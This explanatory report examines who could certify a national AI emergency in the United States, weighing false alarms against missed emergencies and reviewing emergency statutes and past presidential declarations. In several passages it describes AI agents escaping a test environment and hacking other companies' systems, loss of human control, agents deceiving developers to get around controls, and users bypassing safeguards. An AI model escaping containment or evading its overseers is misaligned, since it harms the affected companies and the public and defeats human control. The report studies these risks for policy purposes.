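# Who should have the authority to certify a national AI emergency

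## What does it mean to certify an AI emergency?

Emergency powers are powers that a government may use only in exceptional circumstances such as a war, an epidemic or a flood. They allow officials to do things that ordinary law forbids or slows down, such as clearing a district, requisitioning supplies or ordering a business to stop operating. Because these powers can be abused, the law usually requires a finding that the exceptional circumstances exist. Researchers and legislators have recently begun to ask how such a finding would work for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the large general-purpose models that a few companies build and the agents that run on those models and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step.

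*Certification* is the official finding that the facts amount to an emergency, on which the emergency powers depend. The *certifier* is the person or body whose finding has that legal effect. It could be a president, a minister, the head of an agency, a panel of outside experts, or a legislature. It could also be an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that US lawmakers want "kill switches" for AI, meaning ways to cut off a model quickly, but leave it unclear who would use them and on what grounds.

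### From event to action

A government's response to an emergency has six steps: detection, technical assessment, certification, declaration, use of powers, and review. Different people can be responsible for each step. For example, during heavy rain, a gauge keeper notices that seepage below a dam has doubled (detection). An engineer inspects the wall and estimates a one in five chance of a breach before morning (technical assessment). The county's emergency manager, who has the legal authority to decide, finds that this is an imminent danger (certification). The governor issues a public proclamation, which formally announces the emergency and makes the powers tied to it available (declaration). The police evacuate the houses on the valley floor (use of powers). Months later, a court hears a shopkeeper's complaint that nobody had good reason to close his shop (review).

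The engineer estimated a one-in-five chance, but whether that is enough to get two thousand people out of bed is a judgment about harms and who should bear them. The engineer has no special right to make that judgment. Certification always combines a technical estimate with a judgment like this, which is why people can argue about whether a scientist or a politician should do it.

Certification is easy to overlook when one person holds several roles. A head of government who signs a proclamation, for example, makes the finding and announces it at the same time. A declaration must also come from someone with the power to make it. Senator Bernie Sanders declared a national AI emergency in December 2026, but only the president has that power (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

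Technical plans for AI incidents tend to omit certification. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts the existing work into detection, verification, response and recovery, much like the sequence that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published for computer security incidents. That sequence suits a company dealing with its own machines, which it can shut down without an official finding of an emergency, but a government needs such a finding to order a private company to switch off a product. The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill, would avoid the problem by having no public certifier. Its sponsor, John Kennedy, wants the companies to decide when to press the switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

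Proposals that do involve the state can still leave the decision to certify an emergency implicit. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency would then coordinate an emergency containment "if appropriate", investigate the cause, and require companies to improve their safeguards. The judgment implied by "if appropriate" is the proposal's only certification step. Ortega also gives every public role to a single agency, whereas US civil aviation, one of the proposal's models, divides the work between the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes the rules that follow from them.

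In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need. They argue that governments should choose a lead institution for each class of crisis beforehand. Laws that require developers to report incidents do not establish one. These laws work only if somebody can verify the reports and act on them, and Mengesha and colleagues find that role unspecified.

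### What counts as an emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) limits AI emergencies to time-sensitive threats to national security. It works through three scenarios: a powerful system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it), and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) similarly lists cyberattacks, bioweapon misuse and loss of human control. Across this literature, possible emergencies fall roughly into three groups: loss of control, mass harm through misuse, and the failure of systems people depend on, such as power grids and payment networks.

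Loss of control is the hardest of these to define. Gruetzemacher adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers cases where nobody controls one or more general-purpose systems and people could get control back only at enormous cost, if at all. This definition is sensible for planning but awkward for certification, because the certifier would have to know how costly it will be to regain control before anyone has tried. Not everyone accepts it, either. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that the field lacks a common, clear definition and that other safety-critical industries do not supply one.

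The groups also overlap. Gruetzemacher distinguishes *adversarial* loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it, from *accidental* loss of control, in which, for example, many agents compete for resources so fast that they drain an energy supply or a financial market before a person can step in. The accidental kind is also a failure of critical systems. The difference matters to a certifier mainly because the two kinds need different responses. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like the halts that stop trading on a stock exchange, and deliberate, authorized escalation against an adversary. An automatic breaker doesn't need a certifier during the emergency, but someone must approve its settings in advance.

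How severe an AI emergency must be is a separate question from what kind it is. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as death, mass injury or property loss on the scale of a major natural disaster, and notes that China already classes AI security incidents alongside such disasters. In the US Congress, the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", in the words of WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power. Both were still bills in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

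Laws already in force in California and the European Union define incidents that AI developers must report, a narrower category than emergencies. The term is "critical safety incidents" in California's SB 53 and "serious incidents" in the EU's AI Act. Neither term settles when a government may take control, but both show how legislators have drawn a line so far and where those definitions are flawed.

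### False alarms and missed emergencies

A certifier can fail in two ways. It raises a *false alarm* when it certifies an emergency that does not exist. A *missed emergency* occurs when it fails to certify one that does exist, or certifies it too late to help.

Suppose the certifier believes there is a probability *p* that an alarming report describes a real emergency. Let *F* be the harm a false alarm would cause, and let *M* be the harm that prompt action would prevent in a real emergency. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from certifying and *pM* from not certifying, so certifying is better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If missing an emergency would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the certifier should certify whenever *p* is above 10 percent.

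That formula gives the threshold for certification, but lowering the threshold means fewer missed emergencies and more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. In an invented example, a government receives a hundred alarming reports over several years, of which ten are real. A strict rule certifies five of the real ones and five of the harmless ones, while a lax rule certifies nine of the real ones and thirty of the harmless ones. Going from strict to lax catches four more emergencies but adds twenty-five false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed emergency does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm. The trade-off exists because both rules rely on the same uncertain evidence. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it usually takes time, and waiting too long can mean missing the emergency.

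Under the lax rule, thirty of the thirty-nine certifications are wrong. If real emergencies are rare and very harmful, most of a good certifier's public certifications will be wrong, and the certifier may not keep the post for long.

Both harms are real in the case of AI. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio expects a shutdown to disrupt businesses overnight and to harm the economy if officials trigger it too aggressively or without clear standards. Gruetzemacher, who worries far more about losing control, agrees that containment can itself be a disaster, because the most drastic measures include cutting power that people's life support may depend on. He therefore wants governments to invest in backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity, partly because officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to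 be manageable. In the terms above, this investment lowers *F*, and so lowers the probability at which it makes sense to certify.

Existing law errs on the side of missing emergencies. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that both SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly require reporting only after harm occurs. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage, which would happen outside the developer's systems, where the developer cannot see it. They prefer the approach of the World Health Organization, which requires even a single case of smallpox to be reported. But they also warn against triggers that are always on. Some harms, such as the psychological damage that chatbots do to a small fraction of a very large number of users, have no clear start or end date,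 so counting them as a trigger would make escalation permanent and therefore meaningless.

The evidence behind these findings is modest. Gomez and colleagues built an eight-step test and applied it to ten incidents themselves. They rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard", and the incident they chose to represent loss of control was rated only "alert". Their test is also for deciding when to bring in other countries, which is a less drastic step than using emergency powers. A needless warning to a foreign government wastes some time, but a needless shutdown may close a hospital's records system. Their argument for early triggers therefore seems stronger for detection and assessment than for certification. A government could set a low bar for alerting officials and a higher one for finding that an emergency exists.

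### Five criteria

The two errors are not the only things that matter in a certifier. A perfectly accurate one whom nobody trusted would be of little use, and so would one who took a month. Five criteria serve to compare the candidates:

- Speed is the time between the first report and a finding with legal effect, at whatever hour the report arrives.
- Accuracy is the ability to keep both errors low on the evidence available. A certifier who avoids false alarms by never certifying anything is not accurate.
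- Legitimacy is the extent to which the people who must live with a finding, including those who think it mistaken, have good reason to accept the certifier's right to make it.
- Resistance to capture is the ability to decide against the AI industry's interests. *Capture* means that a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, through money, staff or dependence on its information.
- Resistance to political misuse is the difficulty of certifying on a *pretext*, a stated reason for an official act that is not the real one. It also covers the reverse abuse, in which an official refuses to certify a real emergency because it would be embarrassing.

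Some of these conflict. Consulting more people may improve accuracy and legitimacy, but it takes longer. Certifiers also depend on developers for information. Mengesha and colleagues observe that developers publish different thresholds for dangerous capabilities and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Until there is, every certifier starts from what the company chooses to disclose, which exposes even officials who have never met a lobbyist to a mild form of capture.

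### The test case

At 6 pm on a Friday, an AI developer contacts the government. Several hundred of its AI agents have left a test environment, an isolated set of computers for trying out models, and entered other companies' systems. The developer cannot say whether the agents are contained. Stopping them means shutting down a model that hospitals and banks use.

The example is invented, but it closely resembles the breach of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Every candidate certifier, from the president to the legislature, will face the same decision.

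This case is useful partly because the definitions disagree about it. Under the test that Gomez and colleagues propose, a developer's loss of control triggers escalation immediately, without proof of harm. On their reading of SB 53, the call might not describe a reportable incident until somebody suffers injury or damage, unless the agents had deceived the developer to get around its controls. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, the answer depends on how hard the agents will be to stop, which nobody knows yet. Either error would also be serious. A false alarm would needlessly deprive hospitals of a working tool over a weekend, while a missed emergency would leave several hundred agents out of the developer's control until Monday.

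Testing institutions on invented cases is an established method. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario, then ask how the government would detect the threat, how it would respond, and where the gaps are. The scenarios are meant to be plausible, not to predict events. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of an exercise at the research organization RAND, in which participants played the US National Security Council's Principals Committee and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis.

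A known weakness of the method is that the choice of scenario shapes the answer. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 planning scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list toward it. A sudden cyber incident on a Friday evening favors certifiers who can act quickly and understand software. A plot to build a pathogen with a chatbot's help might unfold over months, with most of the evidence held by intelligence agencies, and a certifier suited to the cyber incident could easily handle it badly.

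## Who could declare an AI emergency in the United States today?

Only the president could declare a national AI emergency. No federal statute provides specifically for one, so the finding would rest on general emergency law, under which the president both certifies that an emergency exists and declares it. Officials below the president can make narrower findings, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two of the country's most powerful AI models offline without any declaration. The president's finding is the broadest, but when an emergency starts inside an American company, most of the powers that finding makes available have little bearing on the company.

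### The National Emergencies Act

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, partly because a president who declared an emergency for one purpose could use it to activate every other emergency power in federal law. The Act contains no such powers of its own. It sets out how a president opens the powers that other statutes contain:

1. The president finds that a national emergency exists and declares it.
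2. The president sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
3. The president names the statutory provisions under which officials will act, either in the declaration or in a later order. Until then nobody may use them.
4. The president and the agencies keep records of the orders and rules they issue, and the president reports the costs to Congress.
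5. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The president can end it sooner, and so can Congress, by a joint resolution that the president may veto.

At least 137 statutory powers open on the president's declaration alone. Thirteen others require a declaration by Congress.

The Act places almost no limits on how the president decides that an emergency exists. According to LawAI's 2024 legal memorandum, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, it does not define "national emergency". It also does not require the president to consult an expert, meet a standard of evidence or publish a technical assessment. A president could certify an AI emergency after a week of tests at CAISI or after a single phone call from a worried executive. If the president refused to certify one after a week of alarming tests, the Act gives nobody else the power to do it.

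### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) more than any other emergency statute. It was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies that LawAI counted under the National Emergencies Act, and the tariffs that the Supreme Court ruled on in 2026 also relied on it. To use IEEPA, the president must find a threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy that originates "in whole or in substantial part outside the United States". The president may then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national.

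In one of LawAI's examples, the president could use IEEPA to ban an AI developer from selling subscriptions abroad until it passes a safety evaluation. President Biden used IEEPA more modestly in his 2023 AI order, telling the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who might be training powerful models for cyberattacks. He relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad, rather than declaring a new one.

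IEEPA therefore suits a case in which a foreign spy steals a model's weights, but not one in which agents escape from an American company's test environment into the systems of other American companies. A president might argue that the agents had reached servers overseas, but the threat would still have originated in the United States. Even with a foreign link, the statute exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and LawAI considers it unclear whether model weights sent abroad would be exempt.

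### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president steer private industry in the interests of "national defense" without a declaration under the National Emergencies Act. Congress's 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, but Trump used the Act at least twice in 2026. In June he told the defense secretary that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The word "may" makes that finding easy to reach. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that on October 22 he determined that oil production and refining were essential to national defense, which could open federal funding for fuel projects. He made that determination twelve days before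 an election in which fuel prices were a liability for him.

Such findings are easier to make because Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of national defense. It added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties now use the Act to subsidize industries they favor. Mehra (2025) reads the definition more strictly in *Executive Orders on AI*, arguing that the president may not use the Act for problems confined to one place or industry unless they have wider consequences for defense. On her reading, both the 2020 order to keep meat-processing plants open and the 2022 order to speed up baby formula production went too far.

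Even Mehra's reading would probably cover the test case. The statute's definition of critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on economic security or public health, and several hundred uncontrolled agents might well threaten banks and hospitals on that scale. The difficulty lies in what the president may do next. Three parts of the Act remain in force:

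- Title I lets the president require companies to fill certain contracts before others, and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities". The government could put its own orders for cloud computing first in a crisis. LawAI also considers whether officials could allocate chips only to companies that meet licensing conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. It judges such a use unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and Biden left it alone even during the COVID-19 pandemic.
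- Title III offers loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to expand production. The president must personally make the findings it requires.
- Title VII includes two powers that could help in an AI incident. Section 705 lets the government obtain information by subpoena, and section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate under an agreement that the president has approved.

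The Act is mainly a tool for getting things made, while the test case calls for switching something off. LawAI calls the argument that the Act covers production and not restriction "legally dubious", but no president has used the Act to shut down a working product.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch. It applies once the president has proclaimed a war or a national emergency and considers action necessary for national security or defense. The government may then close or take over radio stations and any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation within a wide band of frequencies and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

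The wording suits a radio beacon, but LawAI thinks it could arguably cover most of the computers and data centers that run AI models, because computers emit radiation and some AI systems can help people navigate. If a court accepted this reading, the president could close the developer's data center, along with every other service that ran there. LawAI considers such a use unlikely and unprecedented. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, expect that courts would not condone using the Communications Act to make companies submit their models for review. A companion provision lets the president close facilities for wire communication, a term that better describes a data center's connections, but only during a war or the threat of one.

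### Disaster relief and cyber incidents

Two other laws would be easier to apply, but they mainly provide aid. The Stafford Act governs federal disaster relief. A governor normally asks for a declaration, and the president decides whether to make one. The president may act without a request when the responsibility is mainly federal. Mehra notes that the Act's preparedness provisions define a hazard to include "an accidental or man-caused event", so an AI accident might qualify. A declaration would send money, staff and equipment to the places affected. That could help a hospital keep running after a shutdown, but it would not authorize anyone to order the developer to do anything.

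The Homeland Security Act provides for a finding, designed for cyberattacks, of a "significant incident." The term covers an incident that has caused, or is likely to cause, demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, or public confidence, health and safety, among other things. Ball and Frazier write that the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could evaluate whether such an incident was about to occur, drawing on tests by CAISI. Such a finding would open a fund for technical help such as malware analysis and network protection, but Congress attached no powers to it beyond assistance. The test case fits this definition better than it fits any of the president's statutes, and the definition gives the certifier criteria to apply, which the National Emergencies Act does not.

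### An order without an emergency

In the one recent case where the federal government forced advanced AI models offline, it did not declare an emergency. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

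The government did not publish the legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on export controls, which let it send a company an "is informed" letter that immediately imposes a license requirement. It used one in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China and Russia. The government said a trusted company had found a dangerous way around Fable's safeguards, while Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed were minor and already known.

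Export law applies to a domestic emergency only incidentally. American users lost access because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users, and a company that checked nationality could have kept serving them. It is also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export, which is why the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Agents moving between American companies' computers are even harder to classify as an export.

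### The argument over existing powers

Commentators disagree about how far a president could push these statutes. The boldest proposal came soon after the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* urged the president to declare a national emergency immediately and to appoint nonvoting, government-paid directors to the boards of leading AI companies. These directors would read all the internal documents on AI development and report on the risks, so that the government could decide when a pause was necessary. The president would thus declare the emergency before receiving the technical assessment that might justify it.

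The main obstacle to that plan is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War without the approval of Congress. The essay responds that steelmakers were not building a possible threat to the existence of the state, and that government directors would collect intelligence while ownership stayed private. It adds that if the Court still objected, the president could ignore it in a true emergency, as Lincoln defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861. The courts would then have no say over whether the emergency was a true one. The Center for American Progress makes a more cautious case, naming the Defense Production Act and IEEPA among the powers the White House could use on AI.

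Ball and Frazier argue that none of IEEPA, the Communications Act and the Defense Production Act gives the president a sound basis for making companies submit new models for review. Mehra makes a similar argument about the testing and reporting rules that Biden's AI order based on the Defense Production Act. Trump rescinded that order in 2025. These objections concern permanent rules for models that have not yet harmed anyone, so they are weaker against a single order issued during an incident. Mehra objects partly that Biden used the Act against speculative threats, and agents that are already inside other companies' systems are not speculative. The objections still count against reading a statute about production as a power to order shutdowns.

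Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, adds a constitutional objection based on Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when it conflicts with the will of Congress. Congress has held many hearings on AI since 2022 and chosen not to act, and Frazier does not think its inaction invites the president to step in. The opinion supports him less than this suggests, because Jackson also described a middle category, in which Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, and thought that congressional inaction could sometimes enable a president to act there in practice. Jackson voted against Truman because Congress had already set other procedures for seizing property. A president who acted against an AI company today would probably argue that Congress has left the question open. That argument would be harder to make if Congress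 debated a shutdown power and voted it down.

People disagree less about whether AI could cause an emergency. The Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There’s Not an AI National Emergency* dismisses Sanders's December speech as a "boy who cried wolf" moment, but accepts that a widespread cyberattack could be a real emergency. Sanders addressed his demand to Congress. Gioino reports that Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI has been stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee since September, and that he plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

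### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days earlier, he had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their nonstatutory documents. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force is to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

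The White House released few details, so most of what is known about the Force's charter comes from press reports. Hindustan Times lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The Force is to study AI risks to finance, energy, transportation, agriculture, water and emergency services, and to consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it must also consider how the government could respond better using its existing authorities.

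The Force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. It answers to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

The lack of a statute also prevents the Force from certifying an emergency. The legal powers described above belong to the president or to particular agencies, and a task force does not acquire them when the president creates it by announcement. Its reported tasks are to study and recommend, not to manage an incident in progress. It could still have a large influence on certification. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites reports that intelligence agencies want a larger role in evaluating advanced models. Clayton is already the president's principal intelligence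 adviser, so a president would be likely to consult him in an emergency, though the president could ignore his advice.

### The test case

If the developer's 6 pm call reaches the White House within an hour, the president can make the finding alone and sign the declaration that evening, and staff can send it to Congress before midnight. The Federal Register is not published on weekends, but an order can bind a company that has actual notice of it. The letter to Anthropic arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, and the models were unavailable that night.

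The lawyers run into trouble at the third step, where they must list the provisions under which officials will act. IEEPA requires a threat from abroad, and these agents came from an American company. Section 706 would work only if the courts agreed that a data center is a navigational aid. The other statutes would let the government subpoena the developer's logs, allow rival companies to pool information about the agents, and send technical help to the companies whose systems the agents have entered. Those measures are useful, but none of them would stop the agents or require a declaration under the National Emergencies Act.

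The outcome would therefore depend largely on the developer. After making the call, it might agree to shut the model down if the president asked. If it refused, perhaps because it feared lawsuits from the hospitals and banks, the president would have to choose the least implausible reading of a statute and hope the developer obeyed before a court ruled.

Because these powers are weak, a real emergency has to be more probable before certifying is worthwhile. A declaration that cannot stop the agents prevents little harm, while a false alarm would still frighten the model's customers and could lead some hospitals to disconnect it in a hurry. If the harm prevented in a real emergency equaled the harm caused by a false alarm, the president should certify only when a real emergency was more likely than not. With a reliable shutdown power, a much smaller chance could be enough.

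The accuracy of the finding would depend on whom the president asked. On Friday evening the developer would hold nearly all of the evidence, and no law would require the president to have CAISI or anyone else check it. The president's role helps with legitimacy, because an elected president has a better claim than any adviser to decide what risks the country should run. Political misuse is the greater worry, since a certifier who needs no definition and no evidence can as easily punish a company as protect the public. The June order shows how hard it can be to tell punishment from protection. Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities, and Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

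## How have presidents used the power to declare emergencies?

The National Emergencies Act lets the president decide whether an emergency exists, so past declarations are the best guide to how a president would certify an AI emergency. *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list kept by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, had 91 entries by June 2026. Trump declared at least one more in August, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), which restricts trade in power-grid equipment that officials consider risky. About 50 of these emergencies remain in force. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, when he froze Iranian government property, and Trump renewed it in November 2025.

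Presidents have declared most emergencies to impose sanctions. IEEPA requires a declared emergency before a president may freeze foreign assets, so presidents of both parties have declared emergencies over apartheid in South Africa, North Korea's government and the coup in Burma. Goitein (2025) writes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that Congress has largely gone along with this use of emergency powers. Outside IEEPA, she counts only five declarations before 2019, all in response to sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina.

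Presidents now declare emergencies more often. They averaged about seven per four-year term between 1981 and the start of 2025, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* lists 14 under George W. Bush and 12 under Barack Obama (who each served eight years), 13 in Trump's first term and 11 under Joe Biden. Trump declared 12 in the first 20 months of his second term.

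Other counts include orders that use emergency powers without declaring a new emergency. ABC News' *The 911 presidency* reported a 2025 Associated Press finding that 30 of the 150 executive orders Trump had issued in his second term cited an emergency power. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) excludes IEEPA and finds that Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders in one year as any other president since 2000 had issued in four or eight. Its data cover every order or proclamation that contains the word "emergency", so they omit agency actions and may include orders that mention an emergency only in passing.

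### The border wall, 2019

In January 2019 Trump ended a 35-day government shutdown and warned that he would shut the government down again or declare an emergency unless Congress paid for a wall on the Mexican border. He wanted $5.7 billion, but Congress gave him $1.375 billion, enough for 55 miles of fencing. On February 15 he signed the spending bill and declared a national emergency, which he used to redirect $3.6 billion from military construction to the wall.

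Trump's stated reason for declaring the emergency was that criminals, gang members and illegal drugs were entering the country across the border. These were real problems, though Goitein replies that unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low. Her point isn't conclusive, because a border can be in crisis for reasons that a total does not capture. Trump's own words are better evidence. "I didn't need to do this," he said at the announcement, explaining that he wanted to build the wall faster. That remark and the January warning make it hard to believe that he would have declared an emergency if Congress had funded the wall.

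Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office and later called it "unwarranted". Trump declared a new one on the first day of his second term. Goitein writes that crossings had already been falling for a year, and that within weeks Trump pronounced the migrant "invasion" over. He still used the emergency to put the Defense Department in charge of long stretches of federal borderland. The White House said he had inherited "wide open borders" from Biden. In January 2026 he renewed the emergency for another year, in a notice reproduced in AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026).

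### The energy emergency, 2025

Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025. He wrote that inadequate supply had raised prices and created an "active threat to the American people", and that demand from new technology would soon make things worse. *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) describes what followed. The Interior Department sped up environmental reviews for mining and fossil fuel projects. Eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to keep running. Complying for the first 90 days cost a net $53 million. By the end of 2025, similar orders covered coal plants with a combined capacity of more than 3.5 gigawatts.

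The best evidence of another motive is the declaration's definition of "energy", which includes coal, oil, gas, nuclear and hydropower but not wind, solar or batteries. Diamond adds that the administration set out to "kill the wind industry in America", and that its hostility to renewable energy helped cause the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of planned wind capacity. A government that believed the country was dangerously short of electricity would not normally turn away that much capacity. Goitein notes that the United States is the world's largest exporter of oil and natural gas.

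Trump described the energy supply as "intermittent" as well as inadequate, and wind and solar power do depend on the weather. That could justify favoring a coal plant over a wind farm on a still August evening, but not leaving out batteries, which store power for such evenings. The Energy Department also has a reasonable concern about demand. Its August 2025 order for the Campbell plant cited a forecast of "prolific growth" in AI data centers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright says the plant prevents blackouts, while environmental groups see no evidence that the grid has ever needed it for that, according to Boston 25 News' *The Latest* (2026).

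The United States later had something like an energy emergency, when the war with Iran cut the world's supply of gasoline and diesel. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Vowed to Stop an “Energy Emergency”* reports that the emergency powers Trump gained by his 2025 declaration did not bring prices down. He had declared an emergency that suited the powers he wanted, and those powers were of little use in the later shortage.

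### The tariff emergencies, 2025

On February 1, 2025, Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and imposed tariffs on all three countries. On April 2 he declared another over the trade deficit, the amount by which the goods Americans buy from abroad exceed those they sell there, and imposed tariffs on nearly every country. In July he announced a 40 percent tariff on Brazil. Goitein attributes that tariff to Brazil's prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, for trying to overthrow the elected government.

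Vice President JD Vance defended the tariffs, telling Newsmax, "We believe — and we're right — that we are in an emergency," because foreign governments were threatening to cut off critical supplies such as pharmaceutical ingredients. Such a threat could well be an emergency, but it would justify measures aimed at particular countries and goods. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, said that setting tariffs for 80 countries was "policy, not emergency action".

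The trade deficit emergency was probably not a pretext in the way that the wall emergency was. Trump has long said that trade deficits harm the country, and there is little reason to think he was hiding another motive. But the United States has run a deficit for decades, and he called it an emergency because the law required him to declare one before he could act. A reform requiring presidents to give honest reasons would have ruled out the wall declaration but not this one, which only a definition of "emergency" could exclude. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but the emergencies continued, and Trump renewed the trade deficit emergency in March.

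### Why pretext is easy

Biden did something similar in 2022, when he relied on the COVID-19 emergency to try to cancel more than $400 billion in student debt after Congress had declined to act. The Supreme Court blocked the plan. John Yoo, who helped expand presidential power as a Justice Department lawyer under George W. Bush, told the Associated Press that presidents now use emergency powers "to step into a political gap because Congress chooses not to act". In his view, Trump has only taken this practice further.

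The National Emergencies Act sets no condition for declaring an emergency, so a president who wants a pretext needs only to name a real problem, and there is always one. By contrast, if a state's governor could declare a flood emergency only when a river passed a certain height, a dishonest governor would have to lie about the gauge reading, which others could check. Many of the statutes that a declaration activates add their own conditions, but Diamond counts nearly 100 provisions with no meaningful ones. Trump used the energy emergency to invoke one of these, a waiver that removes limits on how the president may direct investment under the Defense Production Act.

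An advantage of leaving "emergency" undefined is that a president can act on a new kind of danger without waiting for a new definition. Nobody in Congress was thinking about AI agents in 1976, so a list of recognized emergencies drawn up that year would have left them out.

### A pretext involving AI

A president who wanted to hurt one AI company would rarely need to invent a problem. Researchers often find ways around the safeguards of advanced models, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. A president could certify an emergency over one company's incident, ignore the other's, and still issue an accurate proclamation. The evidence of pretext would come from comparing how the government treated similar cases, as it did with wind power. People made that comparison after the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, because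 rivals with similar abilities stayed online. Such a comparison can suggest pretext but doesn't prove it, since one company's flaw may be worse, and officials may know things they cannot publish.

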